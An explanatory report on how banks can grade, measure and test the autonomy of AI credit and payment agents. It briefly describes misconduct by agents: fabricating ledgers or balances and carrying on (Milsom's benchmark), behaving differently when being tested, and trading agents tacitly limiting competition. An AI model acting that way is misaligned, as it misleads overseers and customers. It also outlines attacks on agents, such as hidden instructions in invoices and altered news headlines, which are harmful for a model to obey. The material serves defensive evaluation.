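In the last row, the Bank and the FCA's grade depends on the affordability test. If the payment program itself rejects any loan with a ratio below 1.25, and calculates that ratio without the agent's adjustments, the agent is executing within a rule. If the agent can add back the £3,000 repair and pass a firm that had failed, the rule hardly constrains the agent, and "broad autonomy" describes it better.

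The four grades are the same in the first two rows, even though planning changed the decision from refusing the loan to granting it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record this difference on a separate scale for goal complexity. The other three scales cannot record it.

### Uneven steps and mixed levels

Levels rank agents by autonomy, but the steps between levels are not equal. When the officer moves one level, from consultant to approver, the bank loses some advice on how the agent investigates. Moving one more level, to observer, removes the bank's chance to refuse a bad loan.

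Average levels are therefore misleading. A bank with nine agents at level 1 and one at level 5 has an average of 1.4, and so does a bank with six agents at level 1 and four at level 2, but only the first has an agent that nobody can correct. The gap between two adjacent levels can also vary. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing one simple approval may be about as risky as an agent needing none.

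An agent can also have more autonomy in some actions than in others, which a single grade doesn't show. The credit agent can only recommend a loan, but it emails the bakery's owner without asking anyone, which counts as acting autonomously on Han's scale. The email it sent was harmless, but it could use the same tool to send a harmful one, such as an email telling the owner that the bank had agreed to lend.

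Safin and Balta treat autonomy as something a bank can change at each step. A *checkpoint* is a fixed pause for a person's decision, and moves that step towards the approver level. An *escalation* is a pause that the agent starts, for example when documents contradict each other. An agent that escalates has no fixed level even for one kind of action, because it may decide nine loan applications alone and send the tenth to an officer. The bank cannot determine from the agent's design how often it will escalate, so it would have to count cases in the agent's logs.

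It seems better to grade each action separately and report the grade for the most serious action. This takes more work, but a bank already needs a list of its agent's actions to set permissions.

### Stakes

No autonomy scale measures stakes by itself. An agent that issues £5 refunds and one that pays out £40,000 loans both act with approval if a person signs off each payment. Knight Capital's router would have had the same grade on Han's scale despite the damage it did, because it only filled customers' orders.

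Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's *efficacy*, its power to affect the world, separately from its autonomy. They give the same autonomy grade, A.3, to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because it can change nothing except a game, while Claude gets E.3.

An agent that only observes gets E.0. For any other agent, their table of scores amounts to a simple sum:

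$$E = i + j - 1$$

Here $i$ is the agent's impact within its environment, from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive). The environment, $j$, is 1 if simulated, 2 if the agent affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. The sum gives every step equal weight, which is hard to justify, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting. A bank transfer doesn't fit the environment scale, because it is not simulated and moves no physical object. A bank could reasonably give it a 3, since it needs no human intermediary.

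Safin and Balta's scale of *agency*, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect, suits finance better:

1. Reason from the text supplied.
2. Use safe internal tools.
3. Read outside sources.
4. Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it. Zheng and colleagues make reversibility part of permission. At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the harm. Safin and Balta's approach is clearer, because an officer's approval does not make a £40,000 payment any easier to recover.

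The scale still does not account for the size of a loss, so a £5 payment and a £5 million payment both get the top level. It also misses harm that an agent can do without a powerful tool. An agent that only drafts refusals stays at level 4 even if the officer accepts every one. To capture the stakes, a bank has to record the amount, the ease of reversal and the effect on the customer alongside the autonomy level.

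### Autonomy certificates

The certificate that Feng and colleagues propose could come from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. A company paid by the developers it certified would have a reason to be lenient.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, which explains why a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

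The issuer would have to verify that the credit agent with a payment tool never pays without the officer's approval. Feng and colleagues' test does not establish this, because it measures how much help an agent needs, and an agent that needs a lot of help may still pay without approval.

An approval requirement is easier to verify if the payment system enforces it, because the issuer can inspect the system's permissions and try to get round them. Feng and colleagues regard reading an agent's code as only a preliminary check, since it does not show how the agent and user interact. But when the payment system blocks unapproved payments, inspecting its permissions is probably better evidence than watching the agent behave well.

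If the only barrier is a written instruction, the issuer has to rely on trials. When an agent makes no unapproved payment in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate $p$ comes from

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 50 unapproved payments in 50,000 applications. That limit assumes that real applications resemble the trials, which is unlikely if someone is hiding instructions in invoices.

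The issuer would also need a list of the actions that count as consequential. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can recognise them reliably. A bank could supply a list that includes every loan and refusal, but the certificate's reliability would then depend on the quality of that list.

If a software supplier had its agent certified, the bank would still need to have it certified again under Feng and colleagues' rules, because the bank's own tools and records are a new environment. Later changes may be harder to catch because, as Han notes, outside providers can update a model on their own schedule while the bank's settings stay the same. Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever its model materially changes. A bank that rents its model would therefore need a contract that requires the provider to announce updates, or its certificate could lapse without the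 bank knowing.

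## How can autonomy be measured in a running system?

When a bank assigns an autonomy level to its credit agent, it specifies who should decide each loan. To find out how many loans the agent actually decides in a month, the bank has to count, and the result depends heavily on what it counts.

### Decisions and money

Suppose the bank lets the agent approve or refuse small requests alone and sends large ones to loan officers. In one month the agent decides 900 requests averaging £5,000, and the officers decide 100 averaging £200,000.

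For each request $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the agent settled it without a person and 0 if a person decided it. Let $w_i$ be the weight the bank gives that request. Observed autonomy is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, $A$ is the share of decisions the agent completes without a person, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. If the bank weights each request by the amount requested, the result is very different:

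$$A_{\text{value}} = \frac{900 \times 5{,}000}{900 \times 5{,}000 + 100 \times 200{,}000} = \frac{4.5\text{ million}}{24.5\text{ million}} \approx 18\%$$

The second figure is more useful for assessing the bank's losses, while the first is more useful to someone worried about unfair refusals. The first counts customers, and a shop owner refused £5,000 may suffer as much as a manufacturer refused £200,000. Calculating both figures for refusals alone would also help.

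Both figures can change even if the agent behaves the same way. If the bank receives only 50 large requests the next month and everything else stays the same, autonomy rises to 95% by count and 31% by value. To compare two months fairly, the bank should calculate the agent's share within each band of loan size and then combine the bands using the same weights for both months.

The 100 requests that went to officers need a closer look too. Suppose the agent drafted a proposal for each, and the officers approved 95 of them unchanged. The share approved unchanged is

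$$U = \frac{\text{proposals approved without a change}}{\text{proposals reviewed}} = \frac{95}{100}$$

If the officers read all 95 files properly, the agent settled only its own 900 requests, but if they read none, it in effect settled 995. Assuming that those 95 also averaged £200,000, its effective autonomy by value is between 18% and 96%, and a record of outcomes alone cannot narrow that range.

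The bank also needs to know why each request reached an officer. Suppose the size limit sent 80 of them, and the agent sent the other 20 itself because the documents contradicted each other. The agent's escalation rate should leave out the 80, since it had no choice about those:

$$E = \frac{\text{requests the agent chose to hand over}}{\text{requests it could have settled alone}} = \frac{20}{920} \approx 2.2\%$$

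A low escalation rate is reassuring only if the agent can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. No officer sees the requests it wrongly classifies as simple, because they are among the 900 it does not escalate.

### Steps and time between interventions

Counting final decisions gives an agent no credit for the work it does before an officer signs. A measure of how long it works unaided does:

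$$L = \frac{\text{steps the agent takes}}{\text{times a person intervenes}}$$

If each of the 1,000 requests takes 12 steps, and an officer intervenes once in each of 100 requests, $L$ is 120, even though no request took more than 12 steps. The bank would learn more from the typical and longest uninterrupted runs within a single request.

The bank could measure autonomy in minutes instead of steps, but minutes are worse in some ways. The agent that handled the bakery's loan waited two days for an invoice, and those two days would count as autonomous work. A faster model would also appear less autonomous than a slow one doing the same job. Steps, however, are not standardised. One developer might write a single tool that fetches the statements and calculates the affordability ratio, while another might write a separate tool for each.

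The survey Stein cites, in which 68% of deployers let agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened, is from *Measuring Agents in Production*. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. Only 86 of the practitioners had a system in production or in a pilot, and the 68% is based on the 60 of them who answered the question about steps. About 41 of the 60 chose ten or fewer, including 28 who chose four or fewer.

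If the 60 were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

so the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 80%. But the sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues found their respondents through events and a course on agents run from Berkeley, and through LinkedIn, Discord and X, between July and October 2025. They caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Finance was well represented, since 44% of the 69 deployed systems with a stated field were at least partly in finance and banking, but the 68% covers all industries together.

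The question was how many steps a system "can execute autonomously until user input is required". The answers describe what developers believed their systems allowed, and nobody checked them against logs. A low number may also mean only that the task was short. In the interviews, teams attributed their step limits to problem complexity, unpredictable planning by the agent and the need for a quick response.

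A count of steps cannot distinguish an agent that plans its own work from one that follows a fixed order of tasks. The bakery's agent took six steps before the officer saw the file, so it would belong with the 68%, but it chose the evidence that turned a refusal into a loan. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents less freedom than that by fixing the order of tasks in advance. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, although the agent completes each task alone.

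### Inspecting the code

An assessor can learn a lot about an agent without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers graded each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, based on specific settings in the code, and then agreed on a final grade.

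| Attribute | What the researchers looked for | Lower / middle / higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can the agent only converse, use set tools, or run any code? | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Is it sealed off from the computer it runs on? | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Is the exchange between agents fixed, limited or unlimited? | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Does it consult the user always, only about when to stop, or never? | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
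| Observability | Are there dashboards, only logs, or neither? | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

The researchers' overall kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.64. They agreed least about actions, because developers can add their own tools and use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. This is a serious weakness for a bank, whose payment tools would be added by its developers. It is less serious if the bank inspects its own agent, since it can list every tool and test every permission.

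The method is cheap and safe, and a bank can use it before an agent moves any money. It can also reveal settings that an organisation has changed without much thought. Cihon and colleagues found that most applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, but one, Composio, consistently ran the agent's code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default.

An assessor who looks only for AutoGen's "always" setting, which makes an agent ask for human input after every step, can overestimate human control. If the developer has also supplied an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay even though nobody has answered. An application can also have one agent that consults the user while several others work unsupervised.

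Cihon and colleagues also admit that inspecting the code doesn't show how much an approval requirement reduces an agent's autonomy. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. The answer depends on which actions require approval. Needing one approval before making the loan limits the credit agent's autonomy more than needing fifty to open bank statements.

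Code inspection mainly measures what the bank permits. It would show that requests above the size limit go to an officer, but the bank needs logs to learn that 100 out of 1,000 requests went to one last month and that the officer approved 95 of them unchanged.

### Reading usage logs

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sets of such logs because neither was sufficient alone. Records from Claude Code cover whole sessions, but only for one product, used mostly for software. Records from the public API, through which other companies run Anthropic's models, cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link one tool call to the next. Privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the conversations, so a model read and labelled them.

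Measuring only how often people approve an agent's actions can understate how much they supervise it. As Claude Code users gained experience, they were more likely to let the agent run without approving each action, as noted earlier. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one stop and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that people moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

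Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This measure is similar to the escalation rate, but the agent stopped for varied reasons. It offered a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, requested missing passwords or access in 12%, and sought approval for an action in only 11%. A bank should therefore record the reason for each escalation, so that it doesn't mistake 20 loans handed over because of an expired password for caution.

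In the API records, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the model's labels, those saying no person was involved were nearly always correct, but some of those saying a person was involved were wrong.

The choice of unit affects these results too. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times and one that makes a single payment counts once. The finding that only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible therefore doesn't mean that only 0.8% of decisions were. If the credit agent made eleven calls to read and calculate and one to send the money, every loan would end with an irreversible call, even though only one call in twelve would be irreversible.

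The results can also miss rare uses, because Anthropic protected customers' privacy by leaving out groups of similar actions that too few customers performed. An unusual agent at a single large bank would not appear, however much money it moved. Automated cryptocurrency trading did appear, and the model scored it 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. The model had no fixed criteria for either score, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with each other.

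*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's later study of Claude Code sessions, comes closer to measuring who decides. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

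The study also counted the agent's actions after each instruction, which averaged about ten. The agent took about 16 actions when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. The number of actions is therefore only loosely related to who is in charge.

A bank could apply the same method to its loan files. In the bakery's case, the officer made the final decision, while the agent chose which documents to request and how to treat the £3,000 repair. The bank would have to weight these decisions by importance, since a simple count would give the treatment of the repair the same weight as the order of paragraphs in the memorandum. It would also have to compare the model's attributions with those made by people on a sample of files.

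Anthropic excluded sessions that ran without a user taking part, which were a substantial share of activity and presumably the most autonomous. It also could not see whether anyone used the work afterwards. A bank is better placed because it can record every case its agent handles and later find out which borrowers repaid.

### What a low intervention rate can mean

If people rarely change what an agent proposes, the agent may be reliable, the cases may be easy, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. The intervention rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it combines two quantities. Let $e$ be the share of proposals that contain an error and $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If reviewers change only proposals that are wrong, the intervention rate is

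$$r = e \times c$$

The officers who approved 95 of 100 proposals unchanged had an intervention rate of 5%. The monthly report would look the same whether the agent made five mistakes and the officers caught them all, or made 25 and they caught only five. In the second case, the bank would have made 20 wrong decisions on requests worth about £4 million.

The second possibility is worth taking seriously because reviewers in one controlled test missed most of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. The same problem may occur in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly every request for a single action but reject more than a third of the plans the agent proposes. Some of that gap is reasonable, since most single actions are probably harmless, but it also suggests that approval rates depend partly on what reviewers are asked to look at.

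When most requests are straightforward, even attentive reviewers can miss an agent's unreliability on awkward ones. Suppose the credit agent gets 1% of straightforward requests wrong and 20% of awkward ones. If 5% of requests are awkward, its overall error rate is about 2%. If the bank then starts lending to newer firms and the awkward share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to almost 7%, even though the model and the officers are the same. The bank would have foreseen this increase if it had tracked the error rate for awkward requests separately.

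To tell the explanations apart, a bank needs roughly the following fields in its logs.

| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A case number attached to every step | Which actions and approvals belong to one decision |
| The amount, and whether the result was a loan or a refusal | Autonomy by count, by value and for refusals |
| Difficulty on arrival, such as missing or conflicting documents, or a ratio close to the limit | Whether the cases were easy |
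| The agent's original proposal and the final decision | Whether the reviewer changed anything |
| Who or what approved it: a named person, a standing rule or another program | Whether a person took part at all |
| Why it reached a person: size limit, the agent's own escalation or a random check | The escalation rate |
| When the reviewer opened the file, which documents they opened, and when they decided | Whether the reviewer could have read it |
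| The result of a second review, for a random sample | The agent's error rate and the first reviewer's catch rate |
| Later repayments, complaints and reversals | Errors that everybody missed |
| The version of the model, tools and settings | Whether the rate changed because the agent did |

The second review is the most important of these and probably the most expensive. The second officer should reach a decision before seeing the agent's proposal or the first officer's decision. If second officers found 20 mistakes in the 95 unchanged files, the bank would know that the agent had made 25 and that the first officers had caught only five. A low number of mistakes overall would point to a reliable agent if there were also few among the awkward requests. If there were many among them, the easy cases would have made the agent look more reliable than it was.

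The sample must include some of the 900 requests that the agent settled alone, with no reviewer to intervene. It must also be large enough, because 60 correct files in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of 5%, by the rule for trials without a failure. Refusals deserve extra checks because a mistaken refusal would not show up in repayment records.

Commercial agents already record some of these fields. Anthropic's logs for Claude Code record whether each action was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from a setting, a program, or a person's permanent or temporary permission. Without the source of the decision, a rule that someone approved in January could look like a new human approval every time it was applied. Claude Code can also record the time spent waiting for permission separately from the time spent on the action. Waiting time is only an upper limit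 on reading time, since an officer may leave a file open while doing something else. A very short wait, such as four seconds for a twelve-page memorandum, is therefore more informative than a long one.

According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, Cowork, the company's agent for office work, links each event to the user's original request and records when an automated check allowed or blocked an action. By default, current versions export only metadata, such as which tool the agent used and when, and leave out the text of its responses and the inputs to its tools. A bank that kept this default and saved no copies elsewhere could count its agent's approvals but could not check later whether they were right.

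## How is an agent tested before it is trusted with financial decisions?

A bank can collect logs only once its credit agent is handling customers' requests, but it needs evidence before then to decide whether the agent should lend without an officer. It can get some by testing the agent in a copy of its systems, where mistakes do no harm, on old files for which it knows the right answers.

### What a test has to show

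The bank needs to test whether the agent is accurate, gives the same answer each time, stays within its limits, and recognises the cases it should hand over.

Consistency matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the credit agent gets 90% of answers right on 100 files. If it always fails on the same ten files, the bank can find out what they have in common and send similar ones to an officer. If it fails one time in ten on every file, there is no such pattern to find, and its chance of getting any one file right eight times in a row is only $0.9^8$, or 43%. The bank has to run each file several times to distinguish between these cases.

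Whether an agent stays within its limits should be scored as pass or fail. An agent that prepares 98% of files correctly but once tries to pay out a loan without approval has failed, and averaging the two results would hide this. The bank should count the attempt even if the payment system blocked it, because only the block kept the agent within its limits.

Testers need two scores to judge how well an agent escalates files to an officer. One is the share of difficult files it escalates, and the other is the share of remaining files it escalates needlessly. The second score matters because an agent that escalates every file never misses a difficult one but saves no work. If 50 of 1,000 test files contain contradictory documents, and the agent escalates 45 of those and 30 of the others, it has caught 90% of the difficult files and needlessly escalated about 3% of the rest. Testers should then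 study the five difficult files it missed.

How good the scores must be depends on the stakes of the decision. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, argues that delegation should also depend on how easily someone can check the decision independently. Lending decisions are hard to check because a lender may not learn for years that a loan was a mistake.

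### How errors accumulate

An agent that is very reliable at each step can be unreliable over a whole task. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error, it completes the task correctly with probability

$$P = p^n$$

At 99% per step, that is about 82% over 20 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 98%.

Checking improves these figures. If each step has an error rate $e$, and a check finds and repairs a share $c$ of the errors before the next step, then

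$$P = (1 - e(1 - c))^n$$

A check that repairs 80% of errors cuts a 1% error rate to 0.2%.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99% per step, with 80% of errors repaired | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 95% |

The independence assumption is usually wrong, and it usually makes the estimate of correct files too low. Errors can cluster, as when a badly scanned bank statement causes several errors in one file and none in the next. With 20 steps at 99% accuracy, the share of correct files could be as low as 80%, if no file had more than one error, or as high as 99%, if the same 1% of files went wrong at every step. The 82% estimate is therefore close to the worst case for an agent that does average 99% per step.

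A check is useful only if it can produce a different result from the agent's. Suppose the agent misreads the bakery's monthly surplus of £1,150 as £1,510. A program that recalculates the affordability ratio from the agent's figure will divide £1,510 by £995 and also get 1.52, comfortably above the bank's limit. A second copy of the same model might make the same mistake when reading the statement. Comparing the figure with the bank's own account records would expose the error.

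Recovery from an error also depends on when the error is caught. The agent can redo a calculation at any point before the money leaves, so the bank should put its strongest check just before the payment.

### Tests of office work

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) tested an agent on the work of a wealth manager's assistant. The agent worked in a simulated office with a document store, a client database, a chat program and a project tracker. The 12 tasks included calculating capital gains, comparing a trust's records with its deed, and arranging a meeting.

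Milsom divided each task into checkpoints and wrote programs to score most of them. In one task, the agent had to work out a client's net worth. It could earn one point for reading the right files, one for the correct total, and two for saving a single line in the right format and folder. The task counted as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With brief instructions, it completed 2 of the 12 tasks and earned 24 of the 49 available points (49%). With instructions that specified the files, the method and the form of the output, it completed 4 tasks and earned 34 points (69%). Milsom calls the brief version "high autonomy" , and in that version the agent had to do more of the planning itself. Neither version involved anyone's approval.

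The agent had more trouble getting files and delivering results than doing arithmetic. It requested web addresses that did not exist, failed to log in, and calculated answers it never managed to upload or send. Detailed instructions helped a lot with calculations but made almost no difference on the three tasks that involved coordinating or messaging people, where the agent earned only about 36% of the points either way.

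The most worrying failure was that the agent sometimes invented ledgers or balances when it could not open the real ones, and carried on. This lowers a checkpoint score by a few points, but a bank should treat it as disqualifying, because an officer who received a neat memorandum based on invented statements would have little reason to doubt it.

The totals imply that the agent attempted each version of each task once, so the results don't measure consistency, and a gain from two completed tasks to four could be partly luck. The scores are also out of date, because late-2026 models are far more capable than GPT-4o. A bank would have to rerun the tasks on the model it planned to use.

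The same goes for the Finance Agent Benchmark, which Milsom describes. Bigeard and colleagues wrote 537 questions of the sort a financial analyst might research, and gave agents web search and access to American companies' official filings. The best agent in 2025 answered about 46.8% correctly, at an average cost of $3.79 per question. The benchmark tests research, which belongs to the information stage of a decision, so a high score would not show that an agent could be trusted to act on what it found.

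Published results can also be wrong. Sisodia left out a widely discussed University of Chicago paper on how well language models analyse financial statements because the university's researchers had withdrawn it after a co-author reported problems with replication.

### Managing a bank's payment liquidity

Banks send each other large payments through settlement systems run by central banks, and the paying bank must have the money available when each payment settles. A bank that sets aside too much money for the day gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. If it sets aside too little, its payments wait in a queue.

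In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave this problem to OpenAI's o3 model. They described three situations in a few sentences each, asked the model what it would do, and ran each situation ten times, each time in a fresh session.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
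| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. There is a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose its opening balance, given the costs of holding money, delaying payments and borrowing. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

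Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. Their results are encouraging, especially since the model had no special training, but the details warrant caution.

In the middle situation, the model consistently sent only the $1. Aldasoro and Desai judge that this was not fully optimal, because it neither kept the whole $10 nor made full use of the expected $2. A test that measured only consistency would have scored this answer at 90%.

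The model may also have been too cautious. When Aldasoro and Desai cut the chance of the urgent $10 payment to 0.1%, it still delayed both small payments in seven runs out of ten. Let $d$ be the cost of delaying an ordinary dollar and $u$ the cost of delaying an urgent one. Holding back the $2 is worthwhile only if

$$0.001 \times 10u > 2d, \qquad \text{so} \quad u > 200d$$

Delaying an urgent dollar would have to cost 200 times as much as delaying an ordinary one. That is possible, but the model had no information about either cost.

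In the third situation, the model seems to have reached a sensible answer through a mistaken calculation. It had to cover a $5 payment in the first period and, with 90% probability, a $10 payment in the second. In each period it had a 99% chance of receiving $5. The summary of its reasoning gives the chance of having to borrow as about 0.045%, on the basis that both incoming payments would have to fail. But with only $5 set aside, the failure of either one would leave the bank short if the $10 payment came. The chance of that is

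$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.99^2) \approx 1.8\%$$

which is 40 times higher. Setting aside $5 is still the cheaper choice at the costs given, so a marker who looked only at the answer would have passed it. With less reliable incoming payments, the same mistake could leave a bank badly short of money. Changing the numbers until the right answer changes is a good way to find such errors.

Ten runs are also very few, because a model that would answer differently about a quarter of the time could still give the same answer in all ten.

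Aldasoro and Desai then had ChatGPT, in a mode that lets it operate a web browser, fill in a questionnaire about similar situations. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with such cases, which is what a bank would want. However, the form listed verifying or flagging the payments as possible answers, a hint the agent would not get when handling real payments.

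No money moved in any of these tests, and no other banks responded to what the model did. The descriptions also gave the model the probabilities, which a cash manager would have to estimate.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

A test result applies to a particular agent with particular tools and permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document in which a bank would state exactly what it claims about its agent and what evidence it has. Hsu formerly led the US regulator of national banks, and MLCommons, a nonprofit, sponsors the project. The proposal is a working draft, and no results from its tests have been published.

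The claim is that the agent works reliably within an operating boundary, which has four parts:

$$S = (T, O, A^{\pm}, C)$$

$T$ is the autonomy tier. $O$ is the *operational design domain*, the kind of work, customers, data and country for which the bank intends the agent. $A^{\pm}$ stands for the lists of permitted and forbidden actions. $C$ is the *control envelope*, the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, restricted passwords and a tested off switch.

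The tiers depend on what the agent does and on what happens when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | When it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person carries on |
| T2 | Does a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person carries on |
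| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person takes over |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system enters a safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

An agent with no clear boundary is rated U, for "unprofiled". The tier also depends on evidence of how the agent is used in practice. If a bank's officers approve everything by reflex, its agent is T3, even if it is configured as T2.

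Actions fall into 12 classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo. The classes include reading (A1), drafting (A3), contacting people outside the bank (A7), moving money (A9), changing access permissions (A11) and creating other agents (A12).

An officer approves every loan, which suggests the credit agent is T2, but no officer approves its emails to applicants, and Hsu and colleagues class external messages as hard to reverse. If those emails are material, the bank must either have a person approve them or claim T3 and test the agent accordingly.

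The tests depend on the boundary. At T3, for instance, testers measure how quickly a person takes over and whether the agent passes on the information that person needs. The scenarios include routine files, requests outside the agent's domain, broken tools, out-of-date data, hidden instructions in documents, and attempts to make the agent do something on its prohibited list. Testers repeat the runs and report each measure instead of a single combined score.

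Before testing, the bank sets *floors*, which are conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average score. For an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts, Hsu and colleagues suggest that inventing a fact should count as an outright failure. Under that rule, an agent that made up ledgers, as Milsom's did, would get no profile.

There are three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings and runs nothing. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems. At Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four:

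$$L = \min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)$$

A profile's overall level is the lowest level among its parts, so a bank that paid an outsider to verify its list of actions but only asserted its autonomy tier would have a Level 1 profile. This rule is better than an average because a weakness in any part of the boundary can make the other parts ineffective. Results from a shared test environment, which would allow comparisons between banks, appear separately because that environment differs from each bank's own systems.

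Like Feng and colleagues' certificate, a profile lapses when the agent materially changes. In the money-laundering example, it also expires after a month.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows yet whether two reviewers would give the same agent the same tier, or how many repeated runs are enough. Hsu and colleagues list both as open questions. Profiles also leave out fairness, so a lender's agent could have a Level 3 profile and still consistently refuse applicants unfairly.

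### Rare losses and changed conditions

A benchmark usually counts every error equally, but some of a bank's errors cost far more than others. Suppose removing the officer saves £20 per file, and each additional wrong decision costs the bank £30,000. The change loses money if the agent makes more than one extra error in 1,500 files. By the rule for trials without a failure, the bank would need about 4,500 files in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. A perfect score on 537 questions would still be compatible with an error rate of one in 180, which would cost the bank about £170 per file.

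Even a large number of old files is of limited help in testing how an agent handles rare losses, because the files only cover conditions that have already occurred. For example, testing the agent on ten thousand loans from years of low interest rates shows little about how it would judge borrowers after a sharp rise in rates. The bank can construct cases to test this, but only for conditions it thinks of.

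Irrelevant information can change an agent's financial choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had language models choose between a safe and a risky investment after viewing images unrelated to the returns. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the risky investment's chances. A bank that tested its agent only by asking for probabilities would have missed this effect.

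An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

### Manipulated inputs

Testing an agent on unaltered data shows little about how it would handle an attack. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, at the University of Liechtenstein, built ten trading systems that used language models to judge the sentiment of financial news. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, all ten made money over a 14-month test that ended in April 2025. The researchers then fooled every system by altering some headlines in ways a human reader would hardly notice. They swapped letters for near-identical characters or added hidden text. In the worst case, manipulating the news about one stock on one day reduced the total return by about 18 percentage points.

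A firm that chose among these systems by their returns would have had no warning. Cleaning up unusual characters before the model reads the text should stop this trick, but an attacker can look for another after the firm finishes testing.

### Other agents

An agent can also pass every test on its own and still do harm in a market with other agents. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this by simulating speculators who know something about an asset's true value. When they compete hard, their trades push the price towards that value and use up the profit. If they all trade less aggressively, the price stays wrong for longer and each earns more.

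Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. Each program keeps a table with a value $Q$ for every action $a$ in every situation $s$, and updates it after each trade:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future profits. A program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another.

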